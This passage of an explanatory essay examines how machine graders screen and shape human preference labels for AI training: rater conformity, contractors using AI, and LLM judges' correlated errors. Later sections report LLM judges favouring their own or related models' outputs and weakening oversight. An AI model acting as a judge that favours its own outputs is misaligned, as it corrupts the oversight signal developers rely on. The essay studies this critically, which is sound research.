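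Flipping beat deletion in Nahum and colleagues' training experiments, as long as the LLMs were highly confident. The two findings are compatible. When a factual label has only two possible values, flipping a wrong one corrects it and keeps the item, but flipping a preference between two bad answers still leaves a bad answer preferred.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that these experiments can't show how many good ratings a filter throws away, because their datasets have no true labels to compare against. They also relied mostly on AI judges for their evaluation, and humans checked 50 examples from one dataset. A filter could improve the average answer and yet delete every rating that corrects a bias it shares with those judges.

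In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI asked people to check a filter's decisions. The filter combined two reward models, one of them trained only on labels that people had verified. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it flipped. With one of Skywork's older reward models as the filter, people agreed with only 69% of the kept labels and 57% of the flipped ones, and combining two older models barely improved these figures.

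This tested filtering at scale rather than the screening of raters, because Skywork had used the originally human-labeled pairs in an earlier stage. In a separate comparison, filtering by LLMs alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Agreement with a model is more useful when people have checked the labels used to train it.

Sometimes the machine's label trains a better model even when people disagree with it. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), machine scores matched human choices on about 68% of 5,200 pairs. On the rest, training on the machine's labels produced a better model than training on the human ones. The machine may have been right more often, as it is on 57% of disagreements in the example, or its labels may just have been more consistent and therefore easier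 to learn from. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds that a pair that helps one model can harm another, so usefulness for training is not a reliable sign that a rater was right.

### What "human-verified" can mean

A dataset's description may not reveal which of these rules produced it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *RLTHF* that their method matches fully human-annotated data with only 6–7% of the human work. They tested it on two public datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of summaries. Because they considered the human labels noisy, they first trained a reward model on all of them and flipped every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels for conversations and 20% for summaries. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth in every experiment and as the "Human"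 baseline.

After the flipping, every label in that baseline matched the reward model's preference. The raters still had some influence, because the reward model had learned from all of their labels together. But where an individual rater disagreed with the general pattern, the label was flipped to fit it. Xu and colleagues disclose this in an appendix and justify it by the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models with a version that had received no preference training. On conversations, the model trained on flipped labels had a win rate of 55.7%, against 51.0% for the one trained on the originals. On summaries, the gain was only 0.8 points. The flipping may well have removed real errors, but the headline comparison is with human labels that a machine had corrected.

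Ratings described as human can also involve a lot of machine help. Skywork's annotators could use search engines and LLMs as long as they made the final decision themselves. Curation under the full protocol raised the reward model's score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. But as with Scale's live assistant, such help makes later agreement with a similar machine less informative.

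High agreement between a rater and the grader after screening is even less informative, because deleting or overwriting the labels on which they disagree guarantees 100% agreement, even if the rater flipped a coin for every pair. To interpret the figure, a developer needs to know how often the two agreed before screening and what happened to the disputed labels.

### When there is no right answer

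Many preference tasks have no answer key. Suppose 1,000 people compare the two replies to the tired user, and 700 prefer the one that recommends a doctor. If the machine grader also rates that reply higher, screening keeps only those 700 labels. If it rates the reply about sleep higher, screening keeps only the other 300. Either way, the raters now seem to agree unanimously with the machine, and only the number of labels kept still reflects their real views.

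A reward model trained on the screened labels will learn the wrong strength of preference, and possibly the wrong direction. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70:30 split fits best when the doctor reply scores 0.85 higher than the sleep reply, since ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. If all the screened labels favour one reply, a larger gap always fits better, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until some other limit stops it. The scores then imply near certainty, even if the raters had only a moderate majority preference.

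Conditional mutual information can still be useful here if Y stands for another person's choice instead of the right answer. It then measures how much one rater's label reveals about other people's preferences beyond what the machine's label reveals. Zhang and colleagues use a related idea to score workers. In two datasets of subjective labels, they found that after accounting for a label from an LLM, people's answers were still more strongly correlated with one another than further answers from the same LLM were. The raters evidently had something in common that the LLM's label didn't capture. A filter that deletes every disagreement with that LLM would remove much of the evidence for it.

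## How do raters behave when a machine grades them?

Screening removes labels on which the rater and the grader disagree. A rater who expects this may stop giving such labels, and a simple model of her choice predicts when she will stop.

Suppose she prefers answer B and thinks the grader will pick A with probability g. She earns a bonus b if her label matches the grader's, and answering honestly is worth h to her, in the same currency. Reporting B then brings her b(1 − g) + h on average, while reporting A brings her bg. She misreports when A is worth more to her, which works out as:

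b(2g − 1) > h

Suppose the bonus is 50 cents and honesty is worth 20 cents to her. If she thinks the grader has a 60% chance of picking A, switching to A gains her only 10 cents in expected bonus, so she stays honest. At 90%, switching gains her 40 cents, so she reports A. The break-even point is 70%. A bonus of $1 lowers it to 60%, while a bonus of 20 cents or less never makes her switch. In practice, b includes everything that depends on agreement. If low scores can keep her off the next project, b may be far more than the price of one label.

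The rater first gives up the labels where she is surest the grader will be wrong. She can't predict its random errors, so she still uses her own judgment on those pairs, but she can learn its habits. Suppose that on 300 of the 1,000 pairs in the earlier example one answer is much longer, and that the grader always picks the longer one. The longer answer is better on 200 of these pairs and worse on 100. The rater, who is right 75% of the time, notices the habit and starts choosing the longer answer on all 300. Her agreement with the grader rises from 65% to 77.5%, while her accuracy falls only slightly, from 75% to 72.5%. However, she no longer gives the 75 correct labels she used to give on pairs where the grader's habit led it to the wrong answer. In the earlier example, keeping the rejected labels would have preserved those corrections, but here she never records them.

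A rater can produce similar labels without such calculation. She may see a machine's suggestion and come to believe it, or she may hand the task to a model and submit its answer.

### Guessing what the grader wants

The best evidence that people adjust to a machine assessor comes from outside rating work. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) covers situations such as job and university applications. The project included twelve studies with over 13,000 participants (University of St.Gallen, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, 2025). People who knew that an AI would assess them tried to appear more analytical and less intuitive because, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), they believed AI values analytical traits most.

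The belief that AI graders reward analytical people can change behaviour whether or not a particular system does so. A rater who shares it might favour the more technical of two answers, even if she found the plainer one more useful. This is an inference from how people describe themselves to recruiters, which is quite different from comparing two answers.

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, studied a task closer to data work. In November 2024, they paid 208 people on Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, to write captions for 20 photographs. They told 105 people that ChatGPT would grade the captions and 103 that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other. Both groups had the same grading criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate), and a caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its image. Because the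 number of bonuses was fixed, expecting a lenient grader gave people no reason to put in less effort.

The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds against 94). ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded all the captions on a nine-point scale. ChatGPT gave the ChatGPT group lower marks (6.05 against 6.32), so any attempt to please it failed. The students slightly preferred that group's captions (5.07 against 4.97). But after Almog and colleagues adjusted for length, both ChatGPT and the students rated the group's captions lower. The adjusted result calls for some caution because the choice of grader also affected length.

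Participants also seem to have misjudged the human graders. An extra 100 characters in a caption was associated with about one more point from the student graders but only half a point from ChatGPT. Almog and colleagues suspect that participants expected a person to prefer concise captions. In the choice model, that expectation would be a wrong value of g. A rater who makes that mistake doesn't give her honest label and may lose the bonus anyway, and the developer learns neither her opinion nor the label the grader would have given.

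The value of honesty may not be fixed either. Participants graded by a human expected to feel happier about a high score, apart from the money, than those graded by ChatGPT (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale). Almog and colleagues also cite experiments in which monitoring beyond a certain level reduced effort. If being graded by a machine makes the work feel less worthwhile, h falls, and a smaller bonus is enough to make a rater misreport.

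None of these experiments paid people to match a machine's choice between two answers. They support the model's assumptions that people form beliefs about a grader and act on them, but they don't show how often raters misreport their preferences.

### Trusting the suggestion

Raters may defer to the machine even without a bonus, and doing so can be reasonable. In the 1,000-pair example, the machine is right in most of its disagreements with the rater. If she knew this and cared only about being right, she should switch to its answer every time, which would have the same effect as overwriting her labels.

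Schroeder and colleagues' experiment on tagging community conversations shows that a model's suggestions can strongly influence annotators even when no one pays them to agree with it. When annotators worked alone, the themes that at least three of five chose overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% on average. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. For themes that all five annotators chose, the overlap rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance.

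The suggestions also changed which motives appeared common in the community. Annotators tagged 4 of the 200 quotations from New York with the motive "basing decisions on data" when they worked without help, and 19 when they had text suggestions from GPT-4. This would have moved the motive from last place to joint second in a ranking of people's reasons for getting vaccinated. GPT-4's own F1 score, which combines how many of its tags were right with how many of the right tags it found, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the assisted labels served as the answer key.

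Because the task was subjective, those figures can't show whether the annotators became more or less accurate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used tasks with reference answers instead. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including tests of whether raters can spot deception, bias or an unsafe plan. Some raters worked alone, some saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet with brief reasons, and others worked through a task that Gemini had divided into steps and partly filled in. The majority answer of three raters counted as the human verdict.

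Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. But human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on those that Gemini got wrong. On the items the models got right, it rose by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. Unassisted raters could have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all items. By the same figures, assisted raters could have done so on only about 7%.

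Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so they don't prove that the help caused the difference. The comparison also used the models' standalone answers, which sometimes came from versions with web search, while the assistants that raters saw had no web search. Raters therefore didn't always receive wrong advice on a "wrong" item.

Deference does not explain all of the raters' agreement with Sonnet. Its candidate answers appeared in random order, with no sign of which one it ranked first. When its top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one on a dataset about deception, and 16% on one about values. The raters may have found the same wrong answer convincing, and so shared Sonnet's error without any pressure to agree.

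Raters' accuracy also depends on what the machine displays. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of help with unassisted rating. When the model was wrong, showing its verdict, evidence and reasoning cut the odds of a correct human answer by more than half. A rater who would otherwise have been right half the time would be right about 32% of the time. Neither evidence without a verdict nor a verdict alone did statistically significant harm. But estimated accuracy with these displays was still below the unassisted level, and the largest non-significant drop was almost as big as the smallest significant one. Hiding the verdict may help, but this result doesn't establish that it is safe.

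In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied who accepts wrong suggestions. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggested figures themselves so they could control the errors, but told participants that the figures came from an AI. People caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the annotation rules to spot.

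One table suggests that the 31% doesn't reflect blind trust. The suggested figure in that table was correct, but seeing this required knowing a fine point of emissions accounting, and only 21% of people accepted the figure. The rest were evidently willing to overrule the AI and just didn't know the rule. Because everyone saw suggestions, the experiment can't separate the difficulty of the tables from the influence of the AI.

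Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. Among people who had completed a survey on AI a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% made no consistent difference, perhaps because it averaged only 7.5 pence per person. When people had to correct the figures they rejected as wrong, they rejected fewer. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors.

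Agreement between raters won't expose an error if several of them accept the same bad suggestion from a machine. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which mistakes in machine-suggested labels were more systematic than the mistakes people made alone.

### Handing the task to a model

A rater can also submit an LLM's answer without forming a view of her own. In an early study of this practice, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Using keystroke data and a classifier for AI-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used an LLM for the task.

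A second investigation, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put LLM use at around 30% for a summarising task with no instructions about LLMs. Asking workers not to use LLMs and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The LLM-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, while workers who had been asked not to use LLMs included fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

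Almog and colleagues' later experiment suggests that the choice of grader matters. People pasted text into 20.1% of captions when they expected ChatGPT to grade them and 10.4% when they expected a person. Pasting is an imperfect measure of LLM use because the text may come from elsewhere. The figures also count captions rather than workers, so they don't show a decline since 2023. When asked directly, only 13 of the 208 participants admitted using a tool like ChatGPT. When Almog and colleagues offered $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions, 29 said it would.

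The students who graded the captions gave higher marks to those with pasted text. A grader who looks only at the quality of the finished work can therefore reward people for having an AI do it. A machine that checks preference labels can do the same, especially if the rater has consulted the same model that checks the labels.

Working conditions can add to the temptation to use AI. Bianet interviewed a communications expert who worked on a project for a leading AI lab. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. Bianet doesn't say that she used AI, but a rater who won't be paid if she takes the time to answer carefully has an obvious reason to consider it, even if no machine grades her.

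All the estimates above concern writing, so they can't show how many raters delegate a choice between A and B.

### OpenAI's contractors

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published two reports about people who rate ChatGPT's answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors were reading real users' conversations, some of which contained sensitive personal information. The contractors rated and criticised ChatGPT's replies, checking, among other things, that it did not flatter users or present itself as human.

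Eight days later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that companies supplying this labour had removed several contractors for using AI to do the work. He drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for this reason. One called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP".

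One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, which screens applicants with an AI interviewer. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using LLMs to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026), which quotes the report.

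Other contractors review the work for signs of AI, such as repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. An internal document forbids these reviewers to use AI themselves, even to translate or check grammar. It also forbids AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. It instructs reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of relying on one clue, and not to tell the person why they suspect AI. In Slack channels where contractors seek advice from each other, many post an example and ask whether it is AI. One contractor said the answer is usually yes.

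Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. This person sometimes paid no attention and chose answers at random, or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too, but said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". Cox doesn't say whether any of this happened on an OpenAI project.

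The review process keeps a human grader, and the ban on AI is meant to keep that person's judgement separate from the model's. If a contractor asks ChatGPT to rate ChatGPT, the model is rating its own output before any grader sees the label. The grader usually sees only the finished work and has to infer how the contractor produced it. Quick work and repetitive comments can look like signs of AI use, but they may come from an expert or from someone who has seen the same fault 50 times.

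As with Scale's autorater, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that many suspects are innocent if most contractors follow the rules. If 100 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers suspect 70 of them and 5% of the other 900, then 45 of the 115 suspects (39%) did not use AI. These numbers are invented because Cox reports no error rates. Mercor says it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, so software may influence whom it investigates even where reviewers can't use detectors.

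Ratings can also come from a human and still be careless. The contractor who chose at random was giving real human ratings, and a search for AI-style writing would not catch that. Checking agreement with a machine has the opposite weakness, because it rewards raters who copy the machine. In the 1,000-pair example, an honest rater agrees with the machine 65% of the time, someone who clicks at random agrees 50% of the time, and someone who always reports the answer they think is worse agrees 35% of the time. A rater who submits the grading model's own choice can agree 100% of the time, so machine grading would expose the rater who reports the worse answers but give the top rank to the one who did no rating.

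### Learning or conforming

Raters still have reason to consider machine feedback. In Shi and colleagues' study, it corrected real human mistakes on items the models got right, and both kinds of help raised accuracy on a set of questions about bias and fairness by over 30 percentage points. Scale AI's live assistant also led many of the experts who engaged with it to correct wrong answers. A good explanation could also teach annotators the rules that most of them missed in Beck and colleagues' study.

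Cost is a large part of the appeal of machine grading. Grading all the captions in Almog and colleagues' experiment took the three students an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480. ChatGPT did it for $11.67, and writing and running the program took a day. At that price, a company can comment on every label while the rater still remembers the item, and she may apply what she learns to thousands more.

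The problem is that a rater can improve either by learning the guidelines or by learning to follow the grader. The table uses the same rater as before, who is right 75% of the time, and the same grader, which is right 80% of the time. In one column, feedback makes her slightly better at judging every kind of pair. In the other, she copies the grader on a random half of the pairs, as in the earlier copying example.

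| | Before feedback | After learning | After conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all pairs | 75% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Right where the grader is right | 75% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Right where the grader is wrong | 75% | 77.5% | 37.5% |
| Agreement with the grader | 65% | 66.5% | 82.5% |

Her overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so a company that checked only overall accuracy would miss the difference. The cases differ in the third row, and Shi and colleagues propose reporting accuracy this way. Doing so requires reference answers that don't come from the grader. A large rise in agreement with the grader and a small rise in accuracy is a warning sign, but agreement alone is inconclusive, since a rater who learns from a very accurate grader will also agree with it more.

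Raters' own reports are weaker evidence. In Schroeder and colleagues' main experiment, people who saw suggestions felt they understood the task and the community better, but their scores on questions testing that understanding did not improve. Those questions were probably too easy to reveal much learning.

A stronger test would randomly assign raters to receive feedback or not, then later give everyone new items without feedback. Raters who had learned a rule should still apply it. Those who had relied on visible suggestions should fall back towards their old accuracy, as should those who had used an LLM, if they now work under supervision without one. To detect strategic answers, the company would also have to tell raters, truthfully, that no machine will grade the new items and that their answers won't affect their pay. If a rater's choices then move away from the grader's, she was probably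 predicting the grader's choices before. The test may understate what people learned, since Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who had worked with AI were less motivated when they went back to working alone.

Some raters will have sincerely learned the wrong lesson from the grader. If its comments have convinced a rater that longer answers are more helpful, she will keep choosing them even after the company removes the feedback, suggestions and bonus. To detect this, the company needs to test raters on new items where it knows the grader is wrong.

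## Does it matter whether the grader is a human or a machine?

A human grader can teach raters bad habits too. If a senior reviewer rewards long answers, raters will learn to choose long answers, just as they would under a machine with the same habit. Leaving aside how raters react to each kind of grader and who answers for a wrong verdict, this suggests an argument for treating people and machines alike:

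1. A grader is useful to the extent that it is accurate and makes its errors independently of the rater and the rated model.
2. People and machines can both have these properties, and both can lack them.
3. A company should therefore choose a grader by its measured accuracy and independence, and ignore what kind of grader it is.

### Accuracy on checkable facts

The clearest evidence on accuracy comes from tasks that a program can mark. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models write code for 177 programming problems and then judge whether each model's code would pass each of 5,685 tests. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 95%, and those of the small Gemma 3 4B 46%, which is worse than random guessing.

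The same models also judged whether answers had followed simple instructions, such as using no commas. Their accuracy on this task ranged from 81% to 91%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (84%) did worse than Gemma 3 4B (89%). A few lines of ordinary code can check for commas without error, so the best machine grader for one task may be a poor choice for another.

Pombal and colleagues had no human graders to compare with the models. But Shi and colleagues and Nahum and colleagues both found errors in human labels, which suggests that people aren't accurate by default. The tasks differ too much to rank people against machines, but machines can clearly be accurate on code tests too.

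### Accuracy on taste: the alternative annotator test

Questions of taste have no correct answers to check against, so researchers compare the machine's judgments with people's. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether an LLM can replace a human annotator. At least three people and the LLM label the same 50 to 100 items. The researchers then set aside one person at a time and check whether that person's labels or the LLM's are closer to those of the remaining people.

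Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label 100 items, and the researchers set Ana aside. On each item, Ana and the LLM each get a score for the share of the other two people they match. The LLM scores higher on 12 items, Ana scores higher on 10, and they tie on 78. The LLM is therefore at least as good as Ana on 90% of items, and Ana is at least as good as the LLM on 88%. Because an LLM is cheaper, the test gives it an allowance, ε, and asks whether

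ρ_LLM > ρ_person − ε

where each ρ is one of those percentages. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.1 when the people are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.2 when they are experts. With an allowance of 0.1, the LLM's 90% has to be significantly higher than 78%, and in this example it is. The researchers repeat the comparison for Ben and Carla, with a correction for running several tests, and the LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

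The allowance lets an LLM pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Without it, the two-point lead over Ana could easily be chance. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε, almost every LLM failed on almost every dataset with ε below 0.05, and almost every one passed with ε above 0.3. Whether an LLM passes therefore depends partly on how much accuracy the researcher will trade for savings.

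Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. Most models passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews and answering yes/no questions about climate articles. None passed against experts who compared two chatbot conversations, which is the task closest to preference labeling. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of those items, and adding examples or step-by-step reasoning to the prompt did not lead to a pass. The models also failed on four of ten aspects of emotional support for queer teenagers, often ones that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

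Taste explains only some of the failures. In images of skin lesions, the models passed when judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, which are not matters of taste. Newer models might pass where these failed.

The test measures a judge against the people's collective view. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal judge always predicts the majority's label. This is a problem if the majority is wrong. For example, most participants in Beck and colleagues' study rejected a correct emissions figure because they didn't know an accounting rule. On that item, the test would favour an LLM that didn't know the rule over one that did.

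Testing a machine grader against human labels can fail completely if a machine has already screened the raters. Suppose a company deletes every label that its machine grader disputes, then uses the remaining labels to test the same grader. The grader will match every label and pass, even if half of its verdicts are wrong. Less drastic screening has a smaller effect in the same direction. If the company has dropped the raters who disagreed with the machine most often, or if raters have learned to predict its verdicts, the human majority will have moved towards the machine before the test begins. A closely related machine would benefit too.

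### Why 93% agreement can be worse than 79%

Machines often look more reliable than people because they agree with one another more. For *TaP*, a paper on generating Chinese preference data, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three doctoral students to compare pairs of answers to 300 prompts. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the items. Six LLMs from different developers judged the same items, and pairs of them agreed on about 93% on average.

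The study has no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so it can't show which group was more accurate. The group that agrees more could be less accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose every item has one better answer, and two people each pick it 88% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 79% of items (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12). Two LLMs are each right only 80% of the time, but they make mostly the same mistakes. Both are right on 76.5% of items, both are wrong on 16.5%, and they disagree on the remaining 7%. The LLMs therefore agree on 93% of items, even though they are less accurate than the people.

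The difference grows when a company takes a majority vote. Three such people would reach the right verdict on 96% of items, while three such LLMs could do so on at most 83.5%, because a vote can't correct a mistake that all three make.

Agreement sets an upper limit on accuracy. When two judges pick different answers, one of them is wrong, so a pair that disagrees on 20% of items can't average more than 90% accuracy. For a pair that disagrees on 7%, the limit is 96.5%. Higher agreement raises the limit, but it doesn't show that the judges are accurate.

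In the study, the students agreed with the LLMs more often (about 83% of the time) than with one another (about 78%). Jin and colleagues conclude that LLM labels reliably reflect human preferences. The scoring method may also matter. Each LLM scored every pair twice, with the answers in both orders, on four criteria, while a student made one choice and could call a tie. Averaging several scores reduces the noise in a judgement, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share.

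To separate accuracy from shared mistakes, researchers can use a measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which two judges are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. For the two people in the example, both figures are 79%, so k is 0. For the two LLMs, c_obs is 93% and c_exp is 68%, so k is 0.25 / 0.32, or 0.78. Unlike Cohen's kappa, this measure requires an answer key.

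Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models and, like Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions didn't seem to explain it.

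Correlated errors also make a panel of judges less informative than its size suggests. By a standard formula, the average of n judges with an average correlation of r is as noisy as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Hossain and colleagues' ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to 10 / 2.89, or about three and a half, independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found that ignoring the correlation can make one AI system look significantly better than another when it isn't, and that doing so changed the conclusion in up to 28% of their comparisons.

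### Judges and their relatives

A grader who is independent of the rater can still have ties to the rated model. Goel and colleagues had nine LLM judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this was legitimate, because similar models were often accurate too, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

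*Preference Leakage* tests how much a judge's relation to a model affects its judgments. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash served as teachers. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model, the student, on each set of answers. Each teacher then compared the two students' answers. The leakage score measures how much better each student does when its own teacher is the judge. If each student won 60% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, the score would be 20%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with judges less closely related to the teachers.

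| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias was smallest for mathematics and larger for writing. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved it for one pair of teachers, so the judges were apparently responding partly to a familiar style, yet they identified their own students no better than chance. Developers often train a model on text from another company's LLM. If that LLM then grades the raters, it may mark them down for rejecting answers written in its style.

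These results support the advice to measure a grader's independence rather than infer it from the grader's origin, because a close connection doesn't always produce bias. A judge from an older series of the same family showed little bias. When the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the average bias score was close to zero even though each judged its own student.

High overall accuracy can hide self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Pombal and colleagues counted how often each judge wrongly passed code that had failed a test. GPT-5, the most accurate judge in the study, was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models. Its overall accuracy was still 97% because its own failures were a small part of what it judged. But a rater's correction would be most valuable in those cases. On the simple instructions, a majority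 vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, not because it wrote the answer. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge was just as likely to choose the replacement, authorship made no difference.

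With this control, about half of the earlier findings they re-examined lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias in the opposite direction. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 33.5% chance of being the better one, but gave other models' wrong answers an even higher chance. On open-ended questions, however, Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points more than other models' inferior answers. The 20-fold figure for GPT-5 may also partly reflect tests that are hard for it to judge, although Pombal and colleagues say self-preference persists when they control for difficulty.

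A rater who correctly rejects the answer gets a bad grade whether the grading model is biased towards its own answers or can't answer the question correctly. In the first case, the company should use an unrelated model as the grader. In the second, an unrelated model will make the same mistake if it can't answer the question for the same reason.

### Human graders share errors too

Human graders deserve the same scrutiny. Reviewers who took the same training course may all have learned a wrong rule or missed a correct one. In Beck and colleagues' study, a reviewer from the same pool as the participants would probably have agreed with their rejection of the correct emissions figure.

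People also influence one another. After discussing their differences, the two experts in Nahum and colleagues' study agreed about as often as Jin and colleagues' LLMs. Discussion can correct mistakes, but a junior reviewer may also defer to a senior one who controls her next contract. The final agreement rate can't show which happened, so a company that wants independent human verdicts has to record them before the discussion.

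Human graders may also favour answers and people that resemble them. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that recruiters prefer candidates with similar knowledge and skills, and that human annotators sometimes favour long answers, as LLM judges do. A confident tone or a little flattery may sway both the rater and the reviewer. Training can make this worse, because a model trained on human approval tends to keep the faults that people don't notice. A human grader is then less independent of the rated model than she appears, even if she has never used it.

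A machine grader's bad habit can still affect more labels than one person's. Suppose 50 reviewers each grade 1,000 labels, and one of them always rewards length. Her habit affects 2% of the labels, and other reviewers may have habits that pull the other way. If one machine grades all 50,000 labels, the same habit affects every one. The machine could be as accurate as the average reviewer and still do more damage to the data, because its mistakes don't cancel out. A company can account for this by measuring the errors of the whole grading team rather than those of a typical member.

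A company that has these measurements therefore has a fairly good case for ignoring whether the grader is a human or a machine. Buyers of labels usually don't have them, because data companies rarely say which model graded which project. Without that information, a grader's origin is still useful evidence about which mistakes it is likely to share.

### When human judgement is the thing being measured

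A weaker point in the argument is its assumption that there is a right answer for the grader to find. That assumption holds for a code test. But if a developer wants to know which of two replies people prefer, a rater's honest choice is one of the facts the developer is trying to collect. A grader can show that she didn't read the replies or clicked the wrong button. But if it replaces her choice because it rates the other reply more highly, the data no longer record what she prefers.

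A machine can do this even if it predicts people's preferences very well. Take the earlier case in which 70% of people prefer the reply that tells a tired user to see a doctor. A machine that always picks this reply will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people will agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The machine is the better predictor and would do well on the alternative annotator test. But if its choice overrules the raters', the preferences of the other 30% will disappear from the data.

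This objection applies to human graders too, because a senior reviewer who replaces a rater's preference with her own changes the data in the same way. But her preference is also a person's, so the company could add it as another label if she belongs to the group whose preferences it wants to know. A machine's verdict isn't a person's preference, though it can help predict what people prefer.

A defender of machine grading can reply that companies already overrule preferences. Developers don't want a chatbot to give dangerous advice just because users like it, so they write guidelines, often with help from experts, and tell raters to follow them. On this view, if a company may use a guideline to overrule a rater, it may also use a machine that applies the guideline.

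Buyl and colleagues give an idea of how many choices this could affect. They had GPT-4o decide which answer, if either, each of 21 chatbot principles favoured in two datasets of human preferences. They counted a consensus when at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other. The human raters went against this consensus in 28.9% of cases in a dataset from Anthropic and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

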